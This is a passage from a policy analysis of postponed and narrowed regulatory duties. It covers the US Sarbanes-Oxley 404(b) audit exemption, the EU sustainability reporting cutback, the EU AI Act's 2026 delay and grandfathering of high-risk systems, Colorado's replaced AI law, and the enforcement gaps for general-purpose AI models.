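| 2010 | 6,166 | 350 | 5.7% |
| 2011 | 5,459 | 299 | 5.5% |

The number of small companies that volunteered for an attestation peaked in 2009, when the requirement seemed closest, and fell by 31 percent over the two years in which Congress removed it. GAO thinks that some companies were preparing for the deadline. The stock market crash may also have contributed, since it pushed some companies that already had an attestation below the threshold, and they may have kept it. But at least 93 percent of small companies did not volunteer in any given year, including the year before a deadline that the SEC had called final.

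Investors seem to value the audit. Coates and Srinivasan describe a study in which the cost of equity (the return shareholders demand) fell by 1.16 percentage points for companies that had looked likely to have weak controls but then received a clean opinion. In a 2010 survey of 1,001 investors, 65 percent were concerned about the permanent exemption.

A GAO survey may explain why so few companies responded to that demand. Of the 195 companies with an attestation that gave valid answers, 52 percent had more confidence in the accounts of other companies that complied, but only 30 percent thought the audit had raised investors' confidence in their own, and 16 percent thought it helped them raise capital. Each company pays for its own audit, but much of the benefit goes to people deciding whether to trust the market as a whole, so a voluntary system will produce fewer audits than investors would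 like.

On average, 7.5 percent of the volunteers restated (corrected and republished) their accounts each year between 2005 and 2011, compared with 8.9 percent of the small companies without an attestation. GAO cites research finding that the volunteers had better controls to begin with, so their lower rate is probably due as much to that as to the audit. Only 7 to 24 volunteers restated each year, and by 2011 the two rates were practically equal.

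Restatements, like crash reports, include only the errors that someone finds, and an auditor who tests a company's controls is likely to find more of them. Companies whose controls were not audited restated slightly more often despite this lighter scrutiny, so the true gap in errors may be wider than GAO's figures show.

### Companies just above and just below the line

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the threshold to measure the duty's effects. A company with a float of $76 million is much like one with $74 million, except that in 2004 only the first had to comply. Comparing companies just above and below the threshold, a method called regression discontinuity design, removes most of the differences that distort comparisons between large and small firms.

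Complying raised audit fees by 86 percent, or about $528,000 for the average company in the sample. That one-year increase equaled about 0.4 percent of the company's market value of roughly $135 million. Complying companies also reported lower accruals, the part of profit that has not yet arrived as cash and that managers have most room to inflate. Iliev interprets this as more cautious accounting. On net, complying lowered the market value of small companies, so investors seem to have thought the better accounts were not worth the cost.

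The design works only if companies cannot choose whether they fall above or below the float threshold, and Iliev found signs that some had manipulated their float in 2004. If the companies with the most to lose from the audit were the ones that stayed below the threshold, the study understates the audit's cost. On the other hand, it overstates the cost for later years, because compliance was most expensive in 2004, when companies were documenting their controls for the first time and auditors were still learning the standard.

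An SEC study found that the average attestation cost fell from about $821,000 before the 2007 changes to $584,000 after them. GAO put the average at about $350,000 in 2012, for a group that included companies worth up to $10 billion. A small company that started in 2010 would almost certainly have paid much less than Iliev's companies did. Postponement had given small companies the chance to benefit from large companies' mistakes, as its defenders hoped, but Congress removed the duty just as it became cheaper to meet.

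### Staying small to stay exempt

The SEC measured float once a year, on the last business day of a company's second financial quarter. Suppose a company follows the calendar year and outsiders hold 10 million of its shares. If the share price at the end of June is $7.60, the float is $76 million and the company must pay for the audit, but if the price is $7.49, the float is $74.9 million and it does not have to.

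Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, tested whether managers acted on this. Among companies worth up to $150 million, they compared those below the threshold with those already above it, before the law (January 1999 to September 2001) and after the first postponement (June 2003 to December 2005). Their sample had 6,946 observations, each covering one company for one year. The companies above the threshold made a good comparison group because they had little to gain from shrinking. Until December 2005, they could escape only if their revenue and float both stayed under $25 million for two years.

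After the law, exempt companies were 8.5 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to be under $75 million a year later, once the researchers allowed for market movements. The companies closest to the line, with floats of at least $45 million, changed most:

- Their investment fell by 3.3 percent of total assets relative to smaller exempt companies.
- They were 3.2 percentage points more likely than smaller exempt companies to pay cash to shareholders, which lowers the value left in the company.
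- They reduced the number of shares in outsiders' hands by about 4 percent compared with smaller exempt companies.

Exempt companies also seem to have timed their news. In the second quarter, which decided their status, the share of bad news in their press releases was 28.9 percentage points higher than the comparison group's pattern would predict. The size of that estimate is unreliable because it rests on only 175 quarterly observations. Earnings showed a similar pattern, with fewer increases in the second quarter and a rebound in the third. Nondorf, Singer and You, in *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance*, also found that companies near the threshold temporarily lowered their market value in the deciding quarter.

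The investment result matters most because an unbuilt factory is a real loss, unlike most badly timed press releases. It is also the easiest to read too much into. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference in investment between the smaller exempt companies and the comparison group, and only a few hundred companies were close enough to the $75 million threshold for it to affect their decisions. Companies clustered only modestly just below the threshold, and the clustering virtually disappeared after 2010, which fits with the falling cost of the audit.

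Some companies left the public market instead. Coates and Srinivasan report that companies went private at a much higher rate in the 33 months after the law passed, and that the median company that did so was worth $23 million. Most were too small ever to face section 404(b). Low interest rates and a boom in private equity explain some of these exits, but Coates and Srinivasan suggest that some owners may have mistakenly expected the law to apply to them. An uncertain postponement can have that effect even when the rule never applies, because a company deciding in 2004 whether to stay public could not have known that small companies would be exempted in 2010.

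### Weaknesses that went unreported

From December 2007, small companies had to publish their managers' assessment of the companies' controls, but no auditor checked it. The SEC acknowledged in 2009 that some managers might wrongly conclude that their controls worked.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, tried to put a price on this. To estimate the savings, they compared the growth of audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies from 2003 to 2014. The legal blog freewritings.law (2018) gives the number of exempt companies as 5,302. The paper's totals for 2007 to 2014 are:

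| Effect of the exemption | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million |
| Lower operating performance at companies that did not fix their controls | $719 million |
| Fall in market value that came late because companies had not disclosed weak controls | $935 million |

Adding the two costs together would overstate the total loss, because much of the $935 million moved between shareholders. When a share price falls late, investors who bought in the meantime lose, but those who sold to them gain. Comparing only the $719 million cost with the $388 million in savings still suggests that the exemption cost more than it saved. However, nobody can observe an undisclosed weakness directly, so the $719 million depends on an estimate of which companies had one, and on the assumption that an auditor would have found it and prompted a repair.

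Auditors also miss many weaknesses. Among companies that later made a material restatement, only 32.4 percent had reported a weakness beforehand, according to research cited by Coates and Srinivasan. Companies that had reported one were more likely to face lawsuits and SEC sanctions after a restatement, probably because their managers could not claim ignorance. A manager who suspects a problem therefore has a legal reason not to look too hard, especially if the company's auditor isn't looking either.

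### The exemption grew

In 2012 Congress extended the exemption to most newly listed companies for up to five years, and in 2020 the SEC extended it to many companies with less than $100 million in revenue, even if their float was well above the old $75 million limit. One SEC commissioner objected in *Statement on the Rollback of Auditor Attestation Requirements* that investors did not want the change and might demand higher returns to make up for the risk.

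The evidence so far does not show that reporting quality fell after the 2020 change. In *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues compared newly exempt companies with those just over the revenue limit and found no increase in material weaknesses, misstatements or abnormal accruals. The newly exempt companies rarely bought the audit voluntarily. But unlike the companies Ge and colleagues studied, many had already been through years of attestation and presumably kept the controls they had built. The count of weaknesses is a poor guide because fewer people were looking for them. The result on accruals is more reassuring because it is based directly on the accounts.

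SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020) did fix one gap. GAO had recommended in 2013 that companies say plainly whether an auditor had attested to their controls, and the SEC had replied that investors could work it out. The 2020 rule added a box for this to the cover page of the annual report. The box costs practically nothing and lets investors distinguish a company that passed the audit from one that never had it.

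The SEC has also proposed a much broader exemption, which would raise the threshold for the largest category of companies to $2 billion and exempt every company below it from the auditor's check, according to PLI, a legal education organisation. Supporters argue that the current limits are out of date after years of inflation and market growth, according to the accounting firm Schneider Downs. Over two decades, a postponement meant to give the smallest companies time to prepare has led to a proposal that would excuse many mid-sized ones.

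### The EU's sustainability reports

The EU moved from postponement to exemption much faster. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in December 2022, requires companies to report on matters such as greenhouse gas emissions, pollution and working conditions. The reports must follow a common European standard and be checked by an outside party. Listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees published their first reports in 2025. Other large companies were due to follow in 2026, and smaller listed ones in 2027. The three groups together included about 50,000 companies.

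In April 2025 the EU postponed reporting for the second and third groups by two years while legislators negotiated over how many companies the directive should cover. In December they agreed to limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, so most of the second group will never have to report. The exempted companies that had waited to set up data collection saved the money that others had spent on it in 2024. American companies that put off preparing for section 404(b) also saved money because they were eventually exempted.

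Some demand for the data does not depend on the directive. A carmaker that still has to report its supply-chain emissions will ask its seat supplier for energy figures, whether or not the law requires the supplier to report them. Banks need data from borrowers to assess and disclose their own climate risks, and fund managers need company data for disclosures to their investors. Customers of AI vendors similarly ask for evidence about the products they buy. A supplier that refuses can lose a contract, which is a stronger incentive than a small company gets from scattered shareholders who want an audit.

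In July 2025 the Commission recommended a short voluntary standard, so that a supplier could answer many of these requests with one document. The December 2025 agreement also lets companies with up to 1,000 employees refuse requests from reporting companies for information beyond the voluntary standard.

Many of Germany's largest companies applied the new European standards for 2024, in full or in part, although they didn't have to. Germany had missed the July 2024 deadline for writing the directive into national law, so an older and looser reporting law still applied. But these companies had prepared for years, expected the standards to become mandatory, and have many investors to satisfy. A family-owned manufacturer with 400 employees has much less reason to apply the standards voluntarily.

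Plans to continue are weaker evidence than published reports. A company that says it is still preparing may be collecting emissions figures for one customer, or it may intend to publish a full report with an outside check. These surveys also have the same problem as those taken before the GDPR, because firms that sell reporting services often run them. A better measure would be the share of second-group companies that published a report on 2025 to the full standard and paid someone to check it. The American figures suggest this share will be small, since fewer than 7 percent of small companies bought the audit when they still expected it to become compulsory.

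The two exemptions also removed different requirements. Small American companies still have to publish their managers' assessment, but no longer need an outside check on it. The European companies no longer have to report at all, even on the common list of topics. Customers and banks can still request some of that information, but each asks only for what it needs and often receives it privately. The seat maker may send its customer an energy figure and publish nothing about a polluted river beside its factory. Companies with good results have an incentive to publish them, but outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has bad results or never collected the data.

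## Postponed AI rules in the European Union and Colorado

Legislators who postponed company reporting rules later exempted most of the companies that did not yet have to comply. AI rules are following a similar course. In July 2026 the EU delayed its main duties for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months and narrowed some of them. Colorado postponed its AI law, then replaced it with a weaker one before any of the original duties took effect.

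The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applicants, marking exams or scoring borrowers. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment under the product laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do. The provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, must manage its risks, document it and show that it complies before selling it. The deployer, such as an employer that uses the system to rank CVs, must supervise it, keep records and tell workers about it.

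### How the EU moved the date

In May 2023, before legislators had agreed on the final text, the Commission asked Europe's two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for these duties. The bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period, but on 19 November the Commission proposed a postponement. A company that believed the July statement and hired compliance staff that autumn had spent money that its competitors could put off spending.

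The proposal would have left the exact start dates to the Commission. Early in the negotiations, Roccia called the resulting timeline "clunky and uncertain" in *A view from Brussels* and noted that companies might not know the outcome until May. Member states and the Parliament's lead committees had each drafted fixed dates instead, and those prevailed.

Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. The Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal, 2026). Their presidents signed the regulation on 8 July, and the EU published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties would have applied.

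| Duties | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI, and marking AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark content |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of adults without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
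| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

The duties that took effect on schedule give some idea of what would have happened without a postponement. The transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, after two years' notice. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, wanted them postponed too, complaining that companies had in effect had no time to prepare because the main guidelines had only just appeared. Regulators had similarly left websites with little guidance when the GDPR began to apply.

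The amendment also reduced some companies' obligations. The AI Act will no longer apply directly to industrial machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. A component that only improves convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. By August 2027 the Commission must also list the cases in which existing product laws protect people well enough to replace parts of the AI Act. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to watch that list closely because it may reduce their overlapping obligations. Some manufacturers therefore have a reason to wait for the list before spending money on compliance.

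### What is ready and what is missing

By October 2026, one standard had appeared, covering quality management systems for AI providers. The others were still in development a little over 13 months before the first high-risk date. Without a harmonised standard, a company has to interpret phrases such as "appropriate" accuracy for itself, and the regulator may disagree.

Member states are also late in naming their national authorities, which they should have done by August 2025. The German parliament was due to pass its law only on 11 June 2026, according to Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026). The law makes the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, the central authority. The amendment also gave every country until August 2027 to open a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can test AI before selling it.

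A shortage of certifiers, the main problem with the EU's medical device rules, should matter much less for the uses in Annex III because providers can assess most of those systems themselves. Only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need a notified body.

The certifiers that will check AI in medical devices are still working through old device certificates. The AI duties for products start in August 2028, between the last two deadlines for those certificates (December 2027 and December 2028). The amendment lets certifiers already approved under a product law assess AI requirements for now, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. If designation took 842 days, the average under the device rules, a certifier that applied on the last day would be designated in May 2030.

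The amendment provides for a single application and a joint assessment, which should be much faster. But legislators left it unclear what certifiers may do in the meantime. They describe the interim power in the regulation's introduction as lasting 18 months from July 2026, which would end it six months before the product duties start, although the article itself sets January 2028 only as the deadline for applying.

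### One sale protects the whole model

The AI Act has always exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. Recital 39 of the amendment, one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the articles, covers how this exemption works. A provider that has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit before the duties start can keep selling the same type and model with no extra duties or certificates, as long as the design stays the same.

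Suppose two companies make nearly identical tools that rank job applicants. The first sells its tool to one employer on 15 November 2027. The second needs another month of testing and makes its first sale on 15 December.

| | First sale on 15 November 2027 | First sale on 15 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Before selling | No high-risk duties | Manage risks, write documentation, assess compliance |
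| Selling to 300 more employers in 2029 | Allowed, with no high-risk duties | Allowed, with all duties continuing |
| Employers that use the tool | No high-risk duties | Must supervise it, keep records and tell workers |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report under the Act | Must report |
| Significant redesign in 2029 | All duties begin | Must reassess if the redesign is substantial |

The industry group DIGITALEUROPE estimates that certifying one high-risk system costs more than €200,000, plus about €100,000 a year for compliance staff, according to Verdantix's *The Omnibus Might’ve Parked The EU AI Act For Now*. Over four years the second company would pay about €600,000, which is €500 per customer per year with 300 customers, or €30,000 with five. DIGITALEUROPE lobbies for its members, and its estimate is probably too high for a hiring tool, which does not need an outside certifier.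 Even so, the exemption is worth most to small vendors with specialised products.

The exemption covers more new sales than the one for American trucks. Haulage firms had to buy every exempt truck before the standard started, but an AI company needs only one early customer to be able to sell the exempt system for years. Some companies will probably release a product early to a single friendly customer in the autumn of 2027.

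The postponement exempted more systems. A hiring tool first sold in January 2027 would have had to comply with the postponed rules from the start under the original timetable, but now its provider may never have to. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warned that such a system "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless its provider substantially alters it, according to Daily AI Bites, which quotes an interview with Tech Policy Press. However, the Act's bans still cover these systems, and those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Other laws also apply, including the GDPR and the rules against discrimination in hiring.

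How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change, which the Act does not define. For example, a hiring tool may rely on another company's language model, and when that company retires the model, the tool's provider has to switch to another. If regulators treat the switch as a significant change, most exemptions will end within a year or two. If they treat it as routine maintenance, an exempt tool could change almost completely over several years without ever having to meet the duties.

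A strict reading would also encourage providers to keep an old model when a newer one might make fewer errors, much as the device rules discourage manufacturers from improving insulin pumps. A maker of medical devices that contain AI could face both incentives at once. From August 2028, a significant change could trigger the AI duties, and until the end of that year it could also make a lower-risk device lose its old certificate. The Commission could reduce this problem by stating that changes which only correct errors or reduce bias do not end the exemption.

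### A duty to report that nobody has yet

Article 73 of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for widespread breaches and serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

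The amendment did not change the date of this duty, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives as 2 August 2026. In September 2025 the Commission published a draft reporting template to prepare for that date (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Under the amended text, however, the duty almost certainly cannot operate until December 2027, for two reasons.

1. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the provisions that the amendment postponed. Until it applies, no system has that legal status.
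2. A court might look past this problem and use the list in Annex III directly. But the grandfathering clause would still apply. Any system on sale today reached the market before the high-risk duties start, so its provider falls under the Act only if the design changes significantly after that date.

By the same reasoning, incident reports for high-risk products are delayed until August 2028. Under the original timetable, the reporting duty and the rules for high-risk uses would have started on the same day. Legislators moved only the rules for high-risk uses, but this in effect postponed the reporting duty by 16 months as well.

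The EU will miss evidence that the delay could have produced, because it will have no compulsory record of what high-risk AI did before the duties applied, except where another law already requires reports, as for medical devices. The duties on general-purpose models include some incident reporting, but they don't cover a typical hiring tool. By contrast, American regulators have collected crash reports on self-driving cars since 2021, years before any federal rule on how the cars must drive.

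The missing baseline will also make the later figures hard to read, because exempt systems do not have to report even after December 2027. Suppose 1,000 hiring tools are in use in the EU and each causes one serious incident every two years. Each year, providers replace or significantly change 200 of them, which brings those under the Act. Providers report one in five of the incidents they must report:

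| | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents, all tools | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Average number of tools under the duty | 100 | 300 | 500 |
| Incidents the duty covers | 50 | 150 | 250 |
| Reports | 10 | 30 | 50 |

Reports rise fivefold while the number of incidents does not change. Opponents of the Act could cite the increase as proof that the duties do not work, and supporters as proof that AI is becoming more dangerous. Researchers also could not compare exempt tools with compliant ones, because only the compliant tools would have a record. Such a comparison is possible in principle for old and new medical devices.

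Many incidents with hiring tools will be hard to notice. A rejected applicant rarely learns that software ranked her low because of her age, and the provider's 15 days to report start only when the provider or the employer finds out. Under the amendment, the Commission's AI Office gains exclusive supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Providers of high-risk systems in this group will report incidents to the AI Office, while others report to national authorities. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission could still publish a combined count.

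The Commission could fill part of the gap by inviting voluntary incident reports on its draft template now. It should also ask how many people each system has assessed. Voluntary reports would miss most incidents, but an estimate of exposure before December 2027 would be useful even if few incidents were reported.

### What companies have done to prepare

There is little evidence yet on whether companies slowed their preparations after the postponement. The closest is a survey by Ethisphere, which sells benchmarks and advice on corporate ethics. In June and July 2026, it asked ethics and compliance teams at 134 organisations, most large and multinational, about their own use of AI. The amendment took effect at the end of that period, but the provisional agreement was already public, so many respondents probably expected the delay.

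| Practice in the compliance team | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Has a written AI policy | 85% |
| Keeps a list of approved AI tools | 78% |
| Monitors or audits how staff use AI | 32% |
| Requires staff to label AI-generated content | 21% |
| Requires documentation of AI-assisted work | 15% |
| Feels "very prepared" for questions from a regulator, auditor or board | 11% |

Most organisations had a policy, which is easy to write. Far fewer could have supplied the evidence of supervision and records of use that deployers' duties require a few weeks before the original deadline. The respondents were compliance specialists, so other departments in the same companies may be less prepared. However, most of the respondents' AI use is not high-risk, and a team that uses AI only to summarise policies has no legal need for detailed records.

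Only 2 percent of respondents said regulatory uncertainty was holding back responsible use of AI. They worried more about errors and leaks of confidential data. Ethisphere concludes that these teams are not waiting for the EU. This fits the prediction that a delay changes little, but the question was about obstacles to adopting AI, not about when companies planned to spend on compliance. A company could truthfully say that regulation does not hold back its use of AI and still put off its documentation until late 2027.

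In evidence to the German parliament in March 2026, Pawelczyk (2026) cited a Bitkom survey in which 93 percent of companies rated the effort of implementing the EU AI Act as rather high or very high. Expecting that much work gives companies a reason to start early, but also a reason to hope for another postponement.

Research from before the delay gives some support to the idea that companies prepare for rules they expect. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. It recommends that policymakers use the signal from anticipated regulation to get companies to build up staff and skills for responsible AI. About 80 percent of the studies included American participants and fewer than 40 percent included anyone from Britain or the rest of Europe, so they are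 an imperfect guide to the AI Act. If that signal works, postponing the rules weakens it, and breaking a promise not to postpone them probably weakens it further.

Customers may keep some pressure on AI vendors. *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not* argues that many vendors outside the EU will first hear about the Act from a buyer's questionnaire, and that buyers now have more reason to ask for evidence. Its author, Sharma, founded a company in this field and offers no data. The argument is plausible for large buyers, since banks and carmakers already ask suppliers for climate data that the law no longer requires. It is less plausible for a small firm buying a cheap CV-sorting tool. Job applicants bear most of the risk from such a tool but don't choose it.

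### Was the postponement justified?

Supporters of the delay can argue that the necessary standards and authorities were not in place. Legislators wrote in the amendment that keeping the 2026 date would have raised costs too much to be justified. Many companies complying without standards would have hired consultants to guess what the law required, then paid again when the standards came out. Countries without an authority could not have answered companies' questions, and answers might have differed between countries. Bitkom called the extension urgently needed and said it would give companies more legal certainty.

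This argument is stronger for products, which may have to wait for a certifier, than for the uses in Annex III. The provider of a hiring tool could have started testing for bias, writing documentation and keeping logs in August 2026, and refined these steps when the standards arrived. The EU could have started the duties on time and promised not to fine companies in the first year if they made a reasonable effort. Texas and federal truck inspectors both used a period of lenient enforcement.

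Opponents argue that the delay will harm the people these systems assess. When the Commission proposed it, Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns for consumers on financial regulation, warned that a biased model could deny someone a loan (Euronews, 2025). European law already forbids much of this discrimination, but a rejected borrower has to suspect it and then prove it. The documentation and logs that the Act requires would have made that easier. No data exist on how often such decisions go wrong, so nobody can estimate how many people the 16-month delay will affect.

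Some critics think the delay did too little for companies. In the essay *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, that the amendment's changes are mostly cosmetic, and that the EU has only gained more time. If the duties are badly designed, postponing them only delays the problem until 2027.

On balance, some delay for products was reasonable. The case for delaying the Annex III duties by the full 16 months is weak, and the case for exempting more systems is weaker. Legislators could have postponed the duties but kept 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for the exemption. Companies would still have had the extra time to prepare, and every hiring tool launched during the delay would have had to comply by December 2027. Legislators could also have required incident reporting for all Annex III systems from the original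 date, since providers can report incidents to a regulator without a harmonised standard.

### Colorado: postponed, sued over and replaced

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in May 2024. Senate Bill 24-205 covered systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and similar matters. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats groups such as women or older people. Deployers had to assess each system's impact, tell people it was in use and let them appeal decisions that went against them. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law.

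Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act but asked legislators to revise it before its planned start date of 1 February 2026. They tried and failed in the spring of 2025 and again at a special session that August, when they moved the date to 30 June 2026 instead. Companies gained five months but still did not know which duties would survive. In the EU, companies knew what most of their duties would be, even when they did not know when those duties would apply.

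In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's law by name and told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The lawsuit gave companies another reason to wait, much as the dispute over sulphur rules had for power plants in Florida and Texas.

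In May 2026, weeks before the postponed date, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one due to take effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination, which the lawsuit had attacked, along with the impact assessments. It mainly requires telling people when an automated system influences an important decision, explaining unfavourable results and letting people ask for a human review. Requests for more time have since resumed.

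Colorado's total delay of 11 months is shorter than the EU's, but companies that waited have gained more. A company that did nothing after 2024 now has to meet a lighter law, while one that built an impact assessment programme for February 2026 did work that the state no longer requires. Companies that guessed the law would not survive were right, as they were with the American audit rule.

Unlike the EU's law, Colorado's 2024 law had no general exemption for systems already in use, so a hiring tool launched in 2025 would have had to comply on the same day as a new one. Companies therefore had no reason to hurry a launch, and the harm from postponement would have ended when the law took effect.

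The 2024 law would also have required developers to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had probably caused discrimination. Because the law never applied, Colorado has no such reports, and researchers cannot make the comparison they had hoped to make with neighbouring states that had no AI law.

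## AI duties that began before the fines

Legislators postponed the duties in Colorado and those for high-risk systems in the EU. The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and power products such as chatbots, started on schedule on 2 August 2025, but the Commission only gained the power to investigate and fine the companies behind them a year later. Legislators planned this gap, whereas data protection authorities could fine firms from the GDPR's first day but were slow to do so.

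### A year without penalties

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model for regulators and companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for example through help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of human control, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

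Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Before 2 August 2026 the AI Office could request information and access to models but could not require either. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that compliance would become mandatory that month, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In the meantime the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists, MLex reported in August 2025. But it did not announce the panel's 60 members until 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert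 support*, so there was no panel to raise alerts for ten of the twelve months between August 2025 and August 2026. The procedural rules for testing models and imposing fines entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers they govern.

The gap did serve a purpose, because it gave companies time to study the guidance. The code of practice, which details how companies can show that they comply, came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. If fines had also started that August, companies could have been fined for misreading guidance they had only had for a few weeks.

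### Who signed, and what outsiders can see

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Some 26 companies had signed by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The net loss is among small firms. xAI signed only the safety chapter and has to prove by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and the big Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are not on the list either.

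Take-up of the code was far higher than small companies' voluntary take-up of the American audit of financial controls, which stayed below 7 percent every year. But those companies could avoid the audit, while an AI company that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties and must find its own way to show that it meets them. The European Commission also promised that for signatories it would focus enforcement on whether they follow the code, which makes its demands easier to predict, though this was useful to companies only because they expected enforcement to start.

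A signature is weak evidence of compliance, and the public can't check much else. Companies must publish the summary of their training material, but the rest of the documentation goes to regulators or business customers. The big developers' published safety policies don't show whether the duties had an effect, since Anthropic and OpenAI released their first ones in 2023, long before the duties applied.

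The best inside account of the year comes from Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the AI Office as "very cooperative" until August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, with extra questions for providers of the most advanced models. It expected companies to have used the year to work out whether the rules covered them, draft their documents, appoint an EU representative, and sign the code or find an equivalent. Mätzler has some reason to stress how much companies should have done, because the firm sells EU representation. There is still no public figure for how many companies had done it.

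### South Korea's grace period

South Korea also put its broad AI Basic Act into force on 22 January 2026 but promised companies at least a year without fines while they adjusted. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label realistic AI-made content. Those offering "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, must manage risks and make sure people can supervise the systems. Large foreign developers must appoint a local representative.

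The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A company the size of Google would hardly notice it, so the grace period probably makes no difference to the biggest developers. They are more likely to care about an official order or bad publicity.

Start-ups have more to lose and were less ready. Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, surveyed AI start-ups in December 2025 and found that 98 percent had no system for complying. Surveys taken before the GDPR also found low readiness, but those surveys, like this one, were run by groups with a stake in the answer. Fines can't start before January 2027, so it is too early to tell whether companies used the year before fines to prepare.

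### Whether regulation kept models out of Europe

AI companies often blame EU rules when a product reaches Europe late. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, examines this claim. It compares the availability in the US, the EU and Britain of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

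| Compared with the US | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay in getting the model then ranked most capable | 71 days, once | none |

The 71-day delay applied only to the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. European developers could build on the model through its programming interface from the same day as Americans.

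The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release. The percentages imply about 42 in the EU and 26 in Britain. Since these add up to the total, a model that missed both markets evidently counts twice. The researchers attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, which leaves three without a clear main cause.

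Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially over whether companies may train models on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video ran into more trouble than text models. In July 2024, for example, Meta announced that it would keep its next image-reading models out of the EU, citing an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Meta objected to how regulators applied the GDPR to training data, but its text-only models remained available.

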